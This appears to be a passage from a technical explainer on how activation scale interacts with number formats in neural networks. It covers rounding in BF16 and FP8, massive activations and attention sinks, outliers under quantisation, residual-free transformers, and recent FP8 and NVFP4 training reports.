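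Restricting the weights can also limit what a layer can express. When Brock and colleagues removed normalisation from EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, the smallest model lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. They suspect the cause was its depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter reads only one channel. A 3×3 filter of this kind has nine weights, and fixing their mean and variance leaves only seven free choices, compared with 574 out of 576 for a 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels.

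Some tasks need magnitude to carry information. An image generator, for example, needs an input specifying which kind of object to draw, and the standard diffusion transformer uses this input to scale and shift its values. Bill and colleagues tried rotating the values instead, which preserves their magnitude. Rotation alone gave an FID of 84.6, worse than the 72.0 for scaling alone, though it used half as many parameters. Combining rotation with scaling gave 70.9, close to the standard method's 69.3. Karras and colleagues' learned output gain and Zyphra's separate ρ also keep magnitude available where the network needs it.

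Most of these designs still aim for unit scale at the input of each activation function. They calculate or constrain the scale instead of assuming it is about one, and the designer has to repeat that work for every new component. For example, Brock and colleagues had to double the output of a common type of gate because it shrank the values and made training unstable. Two popular methods for randomly altering training images also made some of their networks unstable, possibly by changing the statistics of the inputs. Adding one batch normalisation layer after the first convolution solved that problem, because the layer measures the scale of its input.

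## How scale interacts with number formats and outliers

Philipp's rescaling recipe leaves a network's results unchanged only if the computer can store the rescaled values accurately. Formats with fewer bits save time and memory, but they cover a smaller range or leave larger gaps between neighbouring values. A network can therefore fail even when its scale suits its activation functions, loss and learning rates.

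### Range and precision

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a power of two, and the fraction places the number between that power and the next. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can represent, and extra fraction bits narrow the gaps between them. The gaps double at every power of two, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the size of the number.

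| Format | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.008 | 2 |
| FP8, E5M2 form | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 0.25 | 64 |
| FP8, E4M3 form | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 32 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 and only 7 fraction bits. The 8-bit formats are named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

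Values in a network can easily exceed FP16's range. A normalisation layer that squared its inputs in FP16 would overflow at an input of 256, because 256 squared is 65,536, just above the format's limit. The attention score of 6.2 billion in Gu and colleagues' unnormalised GPT-2 is also far above that limit, though well within BF16's range.

BF16 can lose small additions to large values because of rounding. The next value after 256 is 258, so 256 + 0.9 rounds back to 256. If one neuron of a residual stream holds 256 and 100 branches each add 0.9 to it, one after another, the total stays at 256 instead of reaching 346.

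Weights have the same problem. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 has no effect, however often the optimiser repeats it. This is why developers usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32.

### What a shared scaling factor can fix

Low-precision methods usually divide a group of values by a common factor before rounding and multiply by it afterwards. This fixes some failures but not others:

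| Failure | Example | Does a shared factor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 1,000 in E4M3 | Yes, dividing by 4 brings it into range |
| Underflow | 0.0005 in E4M3, which rounds to 0 | Yes, if the whole group is small |
| Lost addition | 256 + 0.9 in BF16 | No |
| One value far larger than the rest | 1,000 among values near 1 | Often not |

Dividing both terms of the lost addition by 256 gives 1 + 0.0035, which still rounds to 1 because the next representable number above 1 is 0.0078 away. Overflow and underflow depend on absolute scale, but a lost addition depends on the size of the update relative to the stream, so Unit Scaling's multipliers address only overflow and underflow. Beam's scaled residual can't prevent lost additions either, because it shrinks the stream and its updates together, but Beam's developers also keep the stream in FP32.

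### When 32 bits are too few

Philipp normally trained his fully-connected networks in 64-bit arithmetic. To test whether the precision mattered, he retrained those for the waveform-noise dataset in 32-bit. Test error stayed about the same overall. Individual networks changed slightly, which he attributes to training being generally sensitive to tiny disturbances.

The difference appeared when he tuned the learning rate to minimise training error instead. Three networks that could fit their training data in 64-bit precision did far worse in 32-bit, and all three had an initial nonlinearity coefficient above 10⁷. Only one other network with a coefficient that high trained in 32-bit, and its coefficient changed considerably after the first gradient step.

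Philipp explains the threshold by treating rounding error as random noise. He had found that such noise raises a network's error once it reaches about 1/NLC of the inputs' variation, where NLC is the network's nonlinearity coefficient. The relative gap between 32-bit floating-point numbers is about 10⁻⁷, so networks should start to fail at an NLC of about 10⁷, as they did. Test error didn't reveal the problem because networks with such a high NLC generalise badly in any format.

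Large constant offsets also require more precision. If a neuron's value is always close to 1,000 and varies by only 0.00001 between inputs, 32-bit arithmetic stores the same number for every input. No scaling factor can recover the difference, but subtracting the offset before rounding would preserve it.

The same reasoning gives a rough threshold of 128 for BF16 and 8 for E4M3, compared with the recommended range of 1 to 5 for a whole network. Philipp did not test these formats. Real networks may tolerate higher values because rounding errors from different neurons partly cancel.

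### How one value can dominate a layer

A massive activation is a single neuron value hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical value in its layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* quotes a common definition from 2024, which requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values occur in the residual stream, usually at the first token of a text.

That token often serves as an attention sink. Attention weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and in that case the weight tends to collect on a token with little content.

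Suppose a token's stream has 1,024 neurons, of which 1,023 hold 1 or −1 and one holds 1,000. The quadratic mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}023 + 1{,}000^2}{1{,}024}} \approx 31.3$$

A single outlier raises the layer's root mean square (RMS) from 1 to 31.3 and accounts for 99.9% of the mean square. RMSNorm divides every activation by this RMS, which leaves the outlier at 32 and shrinks the other values to 0.032.

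If the weights are about 1/32 in size, as LeCun's rule would give, the outlier then contributes about 1 to each of the next layer's weighted sums, while the other 1,023 values together contribute about 0.03. The sums are therefore nearly constant, and the token behaves like a fixed bias. Learned gains could restore the balance, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that in one small model the outlier's gain fell only to 0.69, compared with a median of about 1.25 for the other neurons.

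Normalisation confines this effect to the token with the outlier. Quantisation, which converts values to a format with fewer bits, can spread it to other tokens, because the outlier may determine the scaling factor for a group of tokens. The next table shows how three formats store the values 0.3, −1.2 and 2 when the scaling factor fits the largest value in the group. INT8 is an 8-bit integer format with 255 evenly spaced levels. E2M1 is a 4-bit floating-point format whose only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

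| Format | Without an outlier | With an outlier of 1,000 in the group |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.30, −1.20, 2.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| E4M3 | 0.29, −1.14, 2.00 | 0.31, −1.26, 1.95 |
| E2M1 | 0.33, −1.33, 2.00 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the outlier, the INT8 levels are 7.9 apart, so all three ordinary values round to zero. E4M3 is less precise than INT8 without the outlier, but the outlier barely affects it because its levels are closer together for smaller numbers. Outliers are therefore most harmful in integer and 4-bit formats.

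### How outliers arise, grow and decline

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracked massive activations through training in its own small models and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Which neurons carry the outliers depends on chance. The three largest neurons did not overlap across three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The outlier neurons emerge early in training. In one version, the final top three were already the largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000.

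The top three neurons' share of the sink token's summed squares kept rising long after that, from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, mainly because the other values shrank.

A token with a large scale receives a smaller gradient through a normalisation layer, as the formula g(cx) = g(x)/c implies. An attention sink collects gradients from many later tokens, so this reduction may be why outliers are useful. When the researchers removed large neurons one at a time from a 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square, even for the largest neuron. Removing that neuron changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so this small model had nothing as extreme as the vector above.

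#### Weight decay

The researchers took the same model near the point where its values peaked and trained it for another 8,000 steps, with or without weight decay. The median size of the values kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual falling rate. The massive activation levelled off when the learning rate was constant.

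They also trained with decay coefficients λ from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay halved the peak. A simple balance gives this result. If the optimiser enlarges a value m at a rate c/m and weight decay shrinks it at a rate λm, growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

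The researchers inferred the form c/m from these same runs, so the match is not an independent test. But the form also implies that the relevant weights grow with the square root of time before the peak, and the researchers measured this growth.

The balance doesn't explain the decline. With λ = 0.1, the outlier shrank even though the length of the weights that produce it rose from 10.8 to 11.5. Each unit of weight produced less activation, and the researchers could not identify why.

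The difficulty of quantisation depends on the ratio of the largest value to the typical one, because a shared scaling factor already removes absolute scale. A smaller outlier therefore does not necessarily make quantisation easier. In one layer of the small model, the outlier peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the median fell even faster, so the ratio kept climbing steadily to about 400.

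#### Removing or enlarging an outlier

In another experiment, the researchers set all the weights that write to the outlier's neuron to zero and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps, and the outlier grew back. When they instead doubled those weights during the declining phase, the outlier's value moved back down. Both responses occurred with and without weight decay.

Training seems to regulate the token's overall scale rather than the outlier neuron specifically. An experiment compared two ways of raising the token's quadratic mean by the same amount: enlarging only the outlier, or enlarging the 16 largest neurons together. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess when only the outlier was enlarged and 71% when all 16 neurons were, even though enlarging only the outlier had distorted the token's direction 11 times as much.

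Suppressing a single outlier may achieve little. In Pythia-410M, removing one of the top three neurons reduced the attention on the sink token by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. The researchers suggest that a suppressed outlier would reappear in other neurons. Differences between random seeds make this plausible, but the researchers did not test it by permanently blocking a neuron, and they ran the removal and enlargement experiments only on the smallest model.

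### Transformers without residual connections

A residual connection lets an outlier persist, because each layer adds to the old value without replacing it. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, tested whether removing these connections makes a model easier to quantise. They measure outliers with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values dominate:

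$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(v-\mu)^2]\big)^2} - 3$$

Here μ is the mean of the values v. For the vector with one value of 1,000, γ is about 1,000.

If the next layer multiplies that vector by an orthonormal matrix whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32, the outlier adds about 31 or −31 to every new value. The ordinary values add variation of about 1, so no neuron stands out any more. In INT8, the levels would be about 0.27 apart instead of 7.9, which is close enough to preserve most of the variation. If the layer also adds the old vector back, as a residual connection does, the outlier of 1,000 returns.

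Mixing d independent values in equal proportions divides their excess kurtosis by d. A network gets this reduction only if its weight matrices stay close to orthonormal during training. Ji and colleagues argue that AdamW quickly moves the matrices away from orthonormality because it rescales each weight's update separately. They instead used KL Shampoo, an optimiser that treats each gradient matrix as a whole, together with orthonormal initial weights and an attention temperature that depends on depth.

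The models had 24 layers and 194 million parameters, and were trained on 13 billion tokens, then quantised without further training. Activations were rounded to evenly spaced integer levels, with one scaling factor per tensor. The table shows average accuracy on eight common-sense reasoning tests, where guessing would score about 35%.

| Bits for weights and activations | Residual, AdamW | Residual, KL Shampoo | Residual-free, KL Shampoo |
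|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 44.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| 8 and 12 | 37.8% | 45.3% | 43.3% |
| 8 and 8 | 36.9% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| 8 and 6 | 38.0% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| 8 and 4 | 34.0% | 34.5% | 34.6% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the residual connections. With 8-bit weights, the residual-free model scored 2.7 points higher than the residual model at 8-bit activations and 6.6 points higher at 6-bit activations. At 4 bits, every model performed at chance. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to KL Shampoo was enough to make the residual model robust at 12 bits.

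The AdamW model scored only 37.9% even with 16-bit activations, which seems too low for coarse quantization levels alone to explain. Ji and colleagues fixed the scaling factors in advance using 32,000 tokens of text, so clipping of unusually large values may also have lowered the score.

The activations fit the theory. In layer 16, excess kurtosis was about 40,500 for the residual model with AdamW and 0.26 for the residual-free one.

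Removing the residual connections has drawbacks. At full precision, the residual-free model scored 1.7 points below the residual model with the same optimiser. It used 9.7% less memory than the residual model with AdamW, but trained at 1.70 steps per second instead of 4.77. The slowdown comes from KL Shampoo, since the residual model also trained at only 1.56 steps per second with it. Switching the residual-free model to Muon raised its speed to 4.60 steps per second but led to a higher loss. Each figure comes from a single training run of a small model, so it is uncertain whether the approach would work at the size of current language models.

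### Low-precision training in 2026

Developers who train in low precision generally convert only the inputs to the large matrix multiplications. The 8-bit linear layers in *Delta-Matching* (2026) use E4M3 for inputs and weights and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. Normalisation and the output layer do not use 8-bit formats, and the master weights and optimiser states stay in FP32.

*Puro-2B* (2026) reports training in FP8 from the first step, with a separate scaling factor for each block of values. Across five model sizes, the loss was only 0.003 to 0.004 higher than with BF16, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained 1.36 times as fast.

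Outliers can still destabilize FP8 training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, reports that suppressing them was crucial for stability. The model was trained with delayed scaling, which sets the scale factor from earlier training steps, so a sudden outlier can exceed FP8's range before the factor adjusts.

Some developers prefer to train in higher precision. Beam's developers used BF16 for most weights and activations, then quantised the model to 8 and 4 bits for release. Even so, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes large outliers after the attention output during development. The developers addressed them with a learned gate on each attention value, which starts almost closed, at about 0.08. Motif 3's developers instead limited what the branches add to the residual stream.

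NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, stores E2M1 values in blocks of 16, each with its own scaling factor. An outlier can therefore erase only its 15 neighbours. Training recipes add two further protections:

- Random Hadamard transforms mix values evenly before rounding, like the orthonormal matrix in the example above. Both inputs to the multiplication undergo the same transform, so it cancels in the result.
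- Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In the BF16 example, 256.9 would become 258 with a probability of 45% and 256 otherwise, so repeated small additions would survive on average.

These protections are not enough on their own for large models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens. With the last 15% of layers kept in BF16, the final loss was within 1.2% of full BF16 training for the 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter model. When they quantised every layer of the smaller model, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can miss such failures.

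The largest example is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its last 16 layers and several sensitive components also stayed in higher precision. At three points during training, the developers switched a copy of the model entirely to BF16 and compared the losses, which differed by less than 0.4% on average. Training later diverged, and switching to BF16 did not prevent this, so 4-bit arithmetic at that stage was probably not the cause.

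Underflow also remains common. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares identical models after 1 trillion training tokens and finds about three times as many zero weight gradients with NVFP4 as with BF16. However, a BF16 model reached a similar number after 10 trillion tokens, so low precision may only make these zeros appear earlier.

Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dory1.0-4B*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of nGPT, which fixes the length of the residual stream, on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, without keeping the first or last layers in higher precision. Training was about 20% faster than in BF16. The fixed length may have made the high-precision layers unnecessary, but Dory also differs from Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model in size, data and architecture.
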